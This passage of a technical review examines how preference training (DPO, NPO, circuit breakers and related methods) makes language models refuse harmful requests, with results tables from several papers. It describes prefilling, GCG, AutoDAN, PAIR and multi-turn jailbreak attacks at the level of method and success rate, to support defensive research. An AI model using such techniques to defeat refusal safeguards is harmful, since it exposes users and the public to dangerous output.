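| Hard positive, easy negative | 74.1 | 66.0 |
| Easy positive, hard negative | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard positive, hard negative | 79.9 | 68.5 |

On the hard test, the hard negative contributed more than the hard positive, and using both added only one point. This is roughly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' finding that most of the learning comes from the chosen response. But even easy triplets produced more than two-thirds of the total gain, and the hard test favors models trained on triplets of the same design. On the natural test, which is fairer, the hard negative was only slightly ahead of the hard positive, and using both was clearly better than using either alone.

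Blair and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the positive and negative in some of the triplets. With 10% swapped, accuracy on the hard test fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. With 30% swapped, it fell to 64.1%, losing half of the gain from training. Accuracy on the natural test fell by less than a point, so an ordinary test would have shown little of this drop.

### From embeddings to generated text

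The biggest difference from preference training is that a contrastive negative moves two embeddings apart, while training on a rejected response lowers the probability of writing a particular text. That probability has to go to other texts, some of which may also be harmful. A search engine also only has to rank a fixed collection correctly, whereas Menezes and colleagues found with DPO that correct ranking is not enough for a model that writes freely.

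The number of negatives differs too. With a single negative, InfoNCE becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{s_+ - s_-}{\tau}\right),$$

which has the same form as the DPO loss, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference model in place of $s/\tau$. But every DPO pair starts with the same weight, whether the rejected response is a near miss or gibberish. InfoNCE finds the hard negatives among many candidates by itself. In ordinary DPO, the developer has to find them beforehand, although some methods, such as Hard Preference Sampling, weight several rejected responses by difficulty.

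Training with one negative per anchor can work about as well as training with many. When Blair and colleagues switched from one hard negative per anchor to InfoNCE with 16 negatives, accuracy on the natural test barely changed (68.6% against 68.7%). The 15 additional negatives were other anchors' positives, so most of them were easy.

"Hard" also means something different for a language model. For an encoder, a hard negative is an example it currently places too close to the anchor, so hardness directly measures the error that training should correct. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a harmful answer it is likely to write. The model may be very unlikely to write a harmful recipe that is close in meaning to a safe answer, and rejecting that recipe would then correct an error it rarely makes. Even this analogy is uncertain, because in coding experiments by Cai, Zhu and colleagues,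 unlikely rejected programs worked better than likely ones.

In safety data, a false negative is a safe answer marked as rejected. A developer who looks for rejected responses that closely resemble the chosen ones could easily introduce false negatives. For the toxic-gas request, the response most similar to a good safe partial answer is probably another safe partial answer, and rejecting it would train the model away from the behavior the developer wants.

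Filtering by similarity would be a poor remedy. In the example about legality, the 95% rule would discard any negative with a similarity above 0.78, including the near-copy that reverses the anchor's meaning. A safe answer and a harmful one might likewise differ only in a few quantities, and the model can learn from such a pair exactly what to leave out. Safety developers can instead have a person or a judge model check whether the rejected response is harmful, however closely it resembles the chosen one.

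## Hard rejected responses in preference training

Researchers have used hard negatives in preference training, but with different definitions of "hard." One method favors rejected responses that score nearly as well as the chosen one, and it produced better answers than ordinary DPO. In another experiment, training on pairs of very similar responses cut a model's refusal rate by more than half. Because the definitions differ, these results conflict less than they seem to.

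### Three meanings of "hard"

A rejected response is *close in representation* to the chosen one if the model turns the two texts into similar internal numbers. It is *close in reward* if a reward model gives both nearly the same score, and *likely under the model* if the model being trained might well write it.

Suppose the chosen response to the toxic-gas request is a safe partial answer, and the model is already fairly cautious. Some possible rejected responses might compare as follows (these are guesses, not measurements):

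| Possible rejected response | Close in representation | Close in reward | Likely under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another safe partial answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blunt refusal | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| A vague but harmful answer | Somewhat | Perhaps | Sometimes |
| The chosen answer with working quantities added | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A recipe from an outside source | Less so | No | Almost never |

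The hardest response in every sense is another safe partial answer, and treating it as rejected would be a false negative. The near-copy with quantities added is probably the most instructive, but it is hard only in representation. The table also depends on the model. A model that usually complied would be likely to produce a recipe in its own words and unlikely to refuse.

### Hardness as a close reward score

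Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, present the main case for hard rejected responses. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, defines hardness by reward score, because they consider it impractical to get good sentence embeddings for text that a model writes word by word. Each prompt has one chosen response and many rejected ones. The method draws a rejected response $y_i$ with probability

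$$q(y_i) = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_{j=2}^{n} e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward score, the sum runs over all the rejected responses, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favors high scores. Take three rejected responses with scores of 1, 0 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\gamma = 5$, the highest-scoring one has a probability of over 99%. With $\gamma = -5$, the lowest-scoring one does.

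Zou and colleagues prove that as $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the loss depends only on the hardest rejected response. They expect that a model that can tell this response from the chosen one will also reject the easier responses. They also object to learning from a full ranking of responses, because it teaches the model to prefer a harmful response to a more harmful one.

In their experiments, however, $\gamma$ rose from −5 to 5 during training, so the model started with the easiest rejected responses and ended with the hardest. They report no run with a fixed $\gamma$, so the gains could come from the gradual increase in difficulty rather than from the hard examples themselves.

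They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, after adding 100 machine-written responses per prompt. These are the results for ordinary DPO and for DPO with Hard Preference Sampling:

| Measure | HH-RLHF: DPO | HH-RLHF: with HPS | PKU-SafeRLHF: DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF: with HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.349 | 2.723 | −5.441 | −5.359 |
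| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.417 | 0.407 |

The reward margin is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, without the factor $\beta$. On HH-RLHF, DPO multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 1.4, and HPS multiplied them by about 15. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset more directly about safety, both methods lowered these odds, DPO by a factor of about 230 and HPS by a factor of about 210.

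A judge model also compared answers from HPS and DPO directly. HPS won 58.7% of comparisons and lost 13.6% on HH-RLHF, and won 56.1% and lost 11.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rest were ties. In a small study of 30 prompts, human raters gave HPS an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82.

HPS's gains in answer quality are real, but the hardness of its rejected responses may not be the cause. The DPO baseline paired the most preferred response with the least preferred one, and Xiao and colleagues found that this rule worked poorly with hundreds of responses per prompt. HPS may have done better partly because the baseline used this rule. HPS may also have avoided the greater damage that Xiao and colleagues saw from high-scoring rejected responses, because it used such responses only late in training.

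The gain in reward margin from HPS also depends heavily on $\beta$. It was large at $\beta = 0.1$, but at 0.25 the margins were −0.146 for HPS and −0.206 for DPO. At 1, DPO had a slightly higher margin than HPS. At $\beta = 0.1$, the HPS model had drifted further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 11.8 against 8.5 for DPO, and some of its larger margin may reflect this extra drift.

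### Why a reward margin is not an attack success rate

Zou and colleagues treat a higher reward margin as a sign that the model will produce less harmful text. But the margin compares two fixed texts, while attack success rate depends on what the model writes under attack. The margin can grow while both texts become less likely and a third, harmful one becomes more likely. In the failed DPO run by Menezes and colleagues, the margin grew but the model never refused.

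Reward margins and safety can also move in opposite directions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, estimated how strongly a model associates each response with its prompt. They then split their preference pairs into a half where this association was similar for the two responses and a half where it was more unequal. Training on the more unequal half produced larger reward margins but less safe models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on that half had safety scores 1.3 percentage points lower on StrongREJECT and 4 points lower on the unsafe prompts in XSTest than one trained on the other half.

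The HPS paper includes no jailbreak test and no attack success rate in its main text or appendices. Its answer-quality tests are a poor substitute because Zou and colleagues sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one, which hides the rare harmful outputs that targeted suppression is meant to remove.

### When similar pairs undo refusal

The main evidence against hard rejected responses comes from work on likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement *benign* when the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and *catastrophic* when it moves to much worse ones.

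They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen words, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
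|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can thus make it output "Yes", because of how language models score words. A model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every word in its vocabulary, and turns the text so far into another vector called a hidden embedding. A word's score, before softmax, is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding.

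Suppose the hidden embedding and each word's vector are single numbers, and a word's number measures how negative its meaning is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1. A step of size one lowers the score of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. In real training the word vectors change too, which pushes "No" back up, so displacement occurs only when the vectors for "No" and "Never" overlap enough to outweigh this.

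For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote the product of two vectors. If $S_w = (2,1)$ and $S_l$ is identical, the score is $5 - 5 = 0$. If $S_l = (-1,2)$, which points in an unrelated direction, it is $0 - 5 = -5$. A higher score means a more similar pair and predicts more displacement. Long rejected responses tend to score high simply because their sums are larger. If $S_l = (4,2)$, for instance, the score is 5, so the researchers adjusted for length when they used the score to filter data.

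The score predicted displacement well. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Similarity in wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. So a pair can share many words without causing displacement if the model represents the two responses differently.

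### The safety experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

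DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training included no competing helpfulness objective that could explain the drop.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labeled pairs with responses from a range of other models caused no drop either.

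The low-scoring pairs mostly had one refusal and one non-refusal, so it is hard to tell whether the filter helped because it removed similar pairs or because it removed pairs that did not differ in harm. A filter that kept every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal would have been a useful comparison.

The comparison with "No" and "Never" also explains only part of the result. It suggests that training on pairs of refusals should move probability toward compliance, and that training on pairs of harmful answers should move it toward refusal. But refusal rates fell when the researchers trained on either type alone. For pairs of harmful answers, a simpler explanation for the drop is that the chosen response is itself harmful.

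The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid rejecting one refusal in favor of another, but provides little evidence about hard *harmful* responses. The model wrote both refusals itself, and they are likely to be close in representation and in reward. Such a pair meets all three definitions of hard but contains no example of the behavior that training is supposed to suppress.

Later work treats displacement as a continuing problem. *Suan* (2026) attributes it to the structure of the gradients in DPO and related methods, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous.

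### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Very easy rejected responses can fail in a different way. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found that when training lowers the probability of an output in a simplified model, the lost probability goes mainly to whichever other output was already most likely. This *squeezing effect* tends to be stronger when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with.

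If training pushes down output $l$ with strength $c$, the scores before softmax change by

$$\Delta z_l = -c\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = c\,p_i \quad \text{for every other output } i,$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of output $i$. Likely outputs therefore get the largest boost. As an invented example, suppose a model has three possible outputs for the toxic-gas request, and take $c = 1$:

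| Output | Before | After rejecting the rare recipe | After rejecting the common recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common recipe | 70% | 78.3% | 56.6% |
| Refusal | 29% | 21.5% | 42.3% |
| Rare recipe | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting the rare recipe makes the model *more* harmful overall. It lowers that recipe's probability by at most one percentage point but raises the common recipe's by more than eight, almost all of which comes from the refusal. Rejecting the common recipe instead raises the refusal's probability by 13 points. This is a good argument for rejecting harmful answers that the model is likely to write.

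The effect need not be harmful. If the refusal had started at 70% and the common recipe at 29%, rejecting the rare recipe would have raised the refusal to 78.3%, so a cautious model might refuse plain requests more often after such training. But if a jailbreak makes compliance the most likely output, the same effect could make the model less safe.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up in the same step, which should help. Ren finds that this cancels the squeezing for one-word outputs. In the example, training the model to prefer the refusal over the rare recipe would raise the refusal from 29% to 53%. With longer responses, the squeezing cancels completely only until the two texts diverge, because the upward and downward pushes then apply to different contexts.

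Ren tested this with a toy model with a 16-word vocabulary. Training only on chosen sequences spread probability more evenly, while training on both chosen and rejected sequences concentrated it on a few words. In DPO runs on real language models, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell after prolonged training. This is consistent with squeezing but could have other causes.

This account also suggests why rejecting the model's own harmful answers did not help Menezes and colleagues. When refusals are very rare, making one recipe less likely mostly makes other recipes more likely.

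In coding experiments by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, unlikely rejected programs worked better than likely ones, which is evidence against always choosing likely rejected responses. Squeezing may do less damage in code if the model's most likely program is often correct.

### Later remedies

Some remedies change the loss rather than the preference pairs. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the responses to soften the downward push on the rejected one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push when the rejected response is already very unlikely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a DPO reward that does not fully account for responses outside the data, and adds a penalty to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL term that keep the probabilities of both responses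 from falling toward zero.

Balanced DPO (B-DPO), the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, gives the two responses different weights. It first estimates the mutual information $I(x,y)$ between prompt and response, which is how much less uncertain the model is about the response's words when it can see the prompt. The weights on the chosen and rejected log-ratios are then

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}.$$

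Zhao and colleagues' method gives the smaller weight to the response with more mutual information, to keep the model from memorizing it. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value used in the main tests, a chosen response with twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected one gets 1.48. They found that for unsafe prompts the safe response usually had more mutual information, so the method usually puts more weight on the rejected response for those prompts.

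They trained three models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Half the pairs had unsafe prompts, and for these the chosen response was always safe and the rejected one always unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before training, after DPO and after B-DPO. StrongREJECT here uses plain harmful requests, GCG adds a string of text designed to defeat refusal, and in PAIR another language model keeps rewriting the request.

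| Model | StrongREJECT | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5, 84.0, 92.0 | 97.4, 93.5, 98.6 | 58, 76, 80 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 47.1, 70.3, 73.5 | 77.0, 65.3, 81.8 | 32, 72, 80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5, 78.9, 85.6 | 75.4, 90.5, 90.9 | 44, 56, 58 |

B-DPO was safest in every comparison, while ordinary DPO made two of the models more vulnerable to GCG. B-DPO's gains over DPO on PAIR are small, given that the test used 50 requests and each one changes the score by two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether over-refusal increased.

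The role of the new weights is less clear. On StrongREJECT, the weights alone raised Qwen2's score from 84.0% to 85.3%. B-DPO also adds a scaling factor to keep the overall size of each update close to that of DPO, and this factor alone raised the score to 86.6%. Using both raised it to 92.0%, so most of the improvement appeared only when the two were combined.

The clearest support for rejecting likely responses comes from a different task, recommendation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained language models to pick a user's next song, book or game from a list of 21 items. Each training example had one chosen item and up to 15 rejected ones, which the baseline method weighted equally. On the music data, the baseline's accuracy was about 62% with one rejected item, 63% with three and 58% with 15, even though the training loss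 kept falling.

Most of the extra rejected items were easy, and their gradients outweighed those of the few that the model still confused with the right answer. The share of confusing items even rose during training, from 6.3% to 7.6%. DynamicPO keeps only the rejected items to which the model assigns a higher likelihood than the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three groups by likelihood and keeps the most likely group. It also lets the model move further from the reference model on harder items.

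DynamicPO raised accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6% on music, from 53.5% to 67.3% on books and from 63.8% to 69.9% on games. Most of the gain came from selecting which rejected items to use. On music, accuracy fell to 58.8% without this selection, but only to 65.9% without the adjustment for drift. A simpler rule that always kept the three most likely rejected items reached 64.9%.

However, a recommendation model, like a search engine, only has to choose from a fixed list, and Hu and colleagues leave tests on dialogue and instruction following to future work. Ordinary DPO also has only one rejected response per pair, so easy rejected responses could outweigh hard ones across a dataset but not within a pair.

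### Can one rule fit the evidence?

The evidence is uneven on whether a rejected response should resemble the chosen one in wording and topic, be harmful where the chosen one is harmless, and be likely under the model.

The condition that the two responses differ in harm has the best support. The model trained on pairs of refusals became less safe, and the safety datasets in which nobody compared the responses before labeling them led to the highest attack success rates. If the responses don't differ in harm, the pair can't show the model what to suppress, however hard the rejected response is.

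The squeezing effect gives a theoretical reason to choose rejected responses that the model is likely to write, and experiments in recommendation support doing so. The evidence for safety is indirect, and the results on code are evidence against it. Choosing likely responses also conflicts with the requirement that they be harmful. As a model becomes safer, it is less likely to write any harmful answer, so a developer who samples likely responses will collect more and more refusals. This is why most of the pairs in the experiment by Razin and colleagues contained two refusals.

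The most doubtful condition is that the rejected response should resemble the chosen one. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that ASRs are high because the model learns to separate pairs by superficial features, which matching style and topic should prevent. But pairs that the model represents too similarly cause displacement. A safe answer and a near-copy with working quantities added might have a high CHES score, and the filter that protected refusals would then discard them. Such pairs might also not cause displacement, since similar wording alone did not predict it. None of these experiments built such pairs and measured refusal or ASR.

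Near-copies that begin with the same words as the preferred response also give the model no direct training on how to begin, because the shared words have the same probability in both responses and cancel out of the DPO loss. For example, pairing a safe answer with a near-copy that adds quantities halfway through can teach the model to omit the quantities, but it doesn't directly train the opening words. Since a refusal depends largely on those words, a developer who wants refusals needs pairs that differ from the start.

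## Training on safe responses, on harmful responses, or on both

Preference pairs whose responses differ from the first word can teach a model to begin with a refusal, but in some attacks the attacker writes the beginning of the response. Training on harmful text can help against these attacks in two ways. Developers can use the text as the rejected response in DPO, which lowers its probability. They can also give the model the start of a harmful answer as context and train it to continue with a refusal. Comparing each method with training on refusals alone shows what the harmful text adds.

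### Recovering from a harmful opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started the base version's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%.

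The opening words of a response can also lead a safety-trained model to produce harmful content. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker supplies those words. Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models the start of a harmful answer, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50% as they lengthened it.

Ordinary training data rarely include answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, because people don't naturally write them. A model that has learned to refuse at once also stops producing harmful openings during reinforcement learning, so that training can't teach it to recover from them. Qi and colleagues therefore built such examples artificially. Training on them makes the model more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer, but doesn't directly lower the probability that it starts one.

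### Separating the two halves of DPO

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao et al.) combines the two roles. Its main objection to DPO is that the weight $w$ in DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of one in a million. If training makes it 100 times as likely and the harmful answer 100 times less likely, $w$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 at the paper's value of $\beta = 0.5$. Learning has nearly stopped, but the refusal's probability is still one in 10,000.

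Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives each half its own loss. For the refusal $y_w$ they use SFT after a harmful opening:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(y_w \mid x \oplus y_{l,<k}\right)\right].$$

Here $x \oplus y_{l,<k}$ is the request followed by the opening of the harmful answer $y_l$, cut off at a random length. For the harmful answer they use negative preference optimization (NPO), an existing loss that needs no chosen response:

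$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Apart from the scaling factor, this is the DPO loss without the chosen response. If $\rho$ is the harmful answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, NPO pushes the answer down with strength

$$\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}.$$

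The strength of the push starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the answer is 100 times less likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest alternative, keeps pushing at full strength, and Zhao and colleagues found that it made a model produce gibberish.

DOOR adds the two losses. The weight on the refusal no longer depends on the harmful answer, so training keeps raising the refusal's probability until the refusal itself is likely. This addresses the failure Menezes and colleagues saw, in which the model ranked every pair correctly but never refused.

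Zhao and colleagues also expect DOOR to generalize better to responses outside the data. Because probabilities add up to one, SFT on a refusal slightly lowers the scores of all other answers, but in DPO this effect cancels between the chosen and rejected responses. This advantage comes from the SFT half of DOOR, and the NPO half partly undoes it, since lowering the score of one harmful answer raises the scores of the others. Both theoretical arguments therefore support giving the refusal its own loss, but neither shows that training must also push harmful answers down.

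### What NPO adds to recovery training

Zhao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. The original model wrote the safe responses, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples wrote the harmful ones. People checked both. The SFT baseline used the same harmful openings as DOOR, so the two runs differ only in the NPO term, and comparing them tests its effect.

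The table gives attack success rates in percent, with Llama first and Gemma second. AutoDAN, like GCG, searches automatically for text that stops a model from refusing, but keeps the text readable. The multi-turn attack builds up to the harmful request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7, 34.6 | 30.7, 19.0 | 19.8, 9.8 | 52.1, 55.4 |
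| SFT after harmful openings | 7.1, 1.0 | 14.3, 15.6 | 13.6, 2.0 | 51.1, 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0, 6.0 | 13.3, 14.8 | 13.8, 4.8 | 52.1, 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5, 0.9 | 9.3, 10.6 | 9.5, 1.5 | 48.9, 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4, 0.5 | 9.3, 10.3 | 8.8, 2.0 | 44.7, 34.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8, – | 4.5, – | 0.0, – | 21.3, – |

Adding NPO cut the GCG success rate by about a third on both models, and the AutoDAN rate by a similar share on Llama. The requests come from HarmBench, which has 400, so a five-point drop is about 20 requests. That drop is probably more than noise, especially since it appears on both models. But Zhao and colleagues optimized these attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones, so an attacker who adapted to the defense might do better.

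Most of the improvement against prefilling came from recovery training, which lowered Llama's rate from 54.7% to 7.1%. NPO lowered it by only another 1.6 points. On the multi-turn test, Llama was slightly safer after NPO and Gemma slightly less safe. With about 100 dialogues per model, each change amounts to two dialogues and is no evidence of an effect. The training data contained no conversations like those in this test.

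DPO also lowers the probability of harmful answers, but it did about as well as SFT against GCG and much worse against prefilling. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusals an even lower probability than the original model did. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the DPO training data in this comparison included harmful openings, which helped DPO in a separate comparison, though less than they helped SFT. Part of the gap between DPO and SFT in the table could therefore be due to the training data.

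W-DOOR, the weighted version, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. The weight of a token is

$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi^*$ is a model already trained with DPO, and both probabilities take the preceding text into account. Zhao and colleagues set $\tau = 5$, so a token that DPO made 32 times as likely counts double. The weights tend to favor words such as "cannot" that turn a response toward refusal.

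W-DOOR produced the only large multi-turn improvement among the methods tested, from 52.5% to 34.7% on Gemma. Its weights come from a DPO model, so the harmful responses had some influence on how the model learned to refuse. But W-DOOR's loss also applies NPO to each token separately instead of to the whole response, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the weights alone.

*Circuit breakers* train on harmful responses by pushing the model's internal representation of each one away from the original model's. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two representations, with negative values set to zero, so the push stops once they are at right angles. A second term penalizes changes to the representations of ordinary text.

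The circuit-breaker model had the lowest ASR in the table for multi-turn attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, but it was weak against prefilling. It was a published model trained on different data, written in the style of HarmBench, which may have helped against GCG and AutoDAN. The training data is a less obvious explanation for the multi-turn result, because those requests came from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

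### Refusals with no harmful text at all

Even the SFT baseline in this table had harmful openings in its training data. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that use harmful text with an SFT baseline trained without any. The data consisted of 100 HarmBench requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 1,000 ordinary conversations. The SFT baseline was trained only on the refusals and the conversations. The paper's own method, Safe Unlearning, adds NPO on the harmful answers. None of the methods used jailbreak prompts in training.

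These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 new harmful requests, in percent:

| Training | Plain requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 25 | 67.8 | 73 | 80 | 87 |
| SFT on refusals | 17 | 54.3 | 68 | 69 | 88 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0 | 24.1 | 34 | 48 | 12 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
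| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 15 | 0 |

Every method that used the harmful answers did far better than SFT on the refusals alone. The pattern also held for a Mistral model and for Qwen2.5 models of 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the Qwen2.5 models, prefilling attacks succeeded 76% to 91% of the time after SFT and never after Safe Unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at the model's internal representations. The model represents a plain harmful request and its jailbroken versions very differently, so learning to refuse one may not help with the others. But the harmful answers to all these versions are much alike, so training the model to make those answers less likely works however the attacker words the request.

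The two DPO runs used the same pairs and differed only in $\beta$. The model's perplexity on harmful answers to the new requests was 1.7 after SFT, 2.2 after DPO with the large $\beta$, and about 855,000 after DPO with the small $\beta$. At that last perplexity, the model gave a typical token of those answers a probability of around one in a million. Attacks also succeeded far less often with the small $\beta$. Suppression thus requires making the rejected response much less likely, which is a reason to use a small $\beta$ despite the extra drift it allows.

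But the SFT baseline was weak. Training on 100 refusals lowered the ASR for plain requests only from 25% to 17%, whereas Menezes and colleagues achieved almost complete refusal with about 15 times as many refusals and some helpful examples. More refusals might have narrowed the gap. Some of the gain may also reflect a general reluctance to answer, since over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 29.6% with Safe Unlearning and to 35.6% with small-$\beta$ DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because circuit breakers gave similar protection with over-refusal of only 5.2%.

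NPO seems to add much less protection in the experiments of Zhao, Cai and colleagues than in those of Zhang and colleagues, probably in large part because the baselines differed. On Llama models, prefilling attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time after SFT with harmful openings and 88% of the time after SFT with no harmful text. Once a model can recover from harmful openings, training it to make harmful answers less likely may therefore add little protection against prefilling. Harmful openings still helped when Zhao, Cai and colleagues added them to DPO, which already makes harmful answers less likely. The two groups' training settings and attacks also differed.

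Later work generally supports training against harmful answers, but it does not support treating these particular methods as a finished defense. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that unlearning harmful outputs protects older open models better than SFT or DPO does. *JPU* (2026) introduces a defense that draws on five known jailbreak methods and beats Safe Unlearning against nearly all the attacks tested. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists circuit breakers among the defenses that other researchers later found not to be robust.

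### Harmful responses with no safe ones

NPO can stop a model from giving a particular answer, but the model needs other training to learn a sensible replacement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term from Safe Unlearning, the models answered harmful requests with meaningless, repetitive text. When they removed the ordinary conversations instead, Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

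Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, present a method that uses only human-labeled *bad* responses. They distrusted the good ones because many chosen responses in public safety datasets are themselves toxic. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), replaces the chosen response in DPO with several answers from the model itself. If $c(y)$ is the log of an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

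$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar{c} - \alpha\,c(y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c(y)$ over the model's own answers, $y_l$ is the human-rejected response, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each side. The main experiment used 11 of the model's answers per prompt. With averaging, a single harmful answer does less damage than it would as the only chosen response.

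Their experiments with Alpaca-7B, an older open model, include a near-ideal comparison of training on safe responses, on harmful responses, and on both. All the runs below used prompts and human-labeled responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored harmfulness (lower is safer), and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Training data and method | Harmfulness | Win rate (%) |
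|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.36 | – |
| Human-chosen responses only, SFT | −0.35 | 35.1 |
| Human-rejected responses only, gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20.1 |
| Human-rejected responses only, loss of the NPO form | −0.91 | 34.3 |
| Human-chosen over human-rejected, DPO | −1.02 | 32.4 |
| Model's own answers over human-rejected, DPO | −2.97 | 52.4 |
| Model's own answers over human-rejected, D2O | −4.27 | 61.8 |
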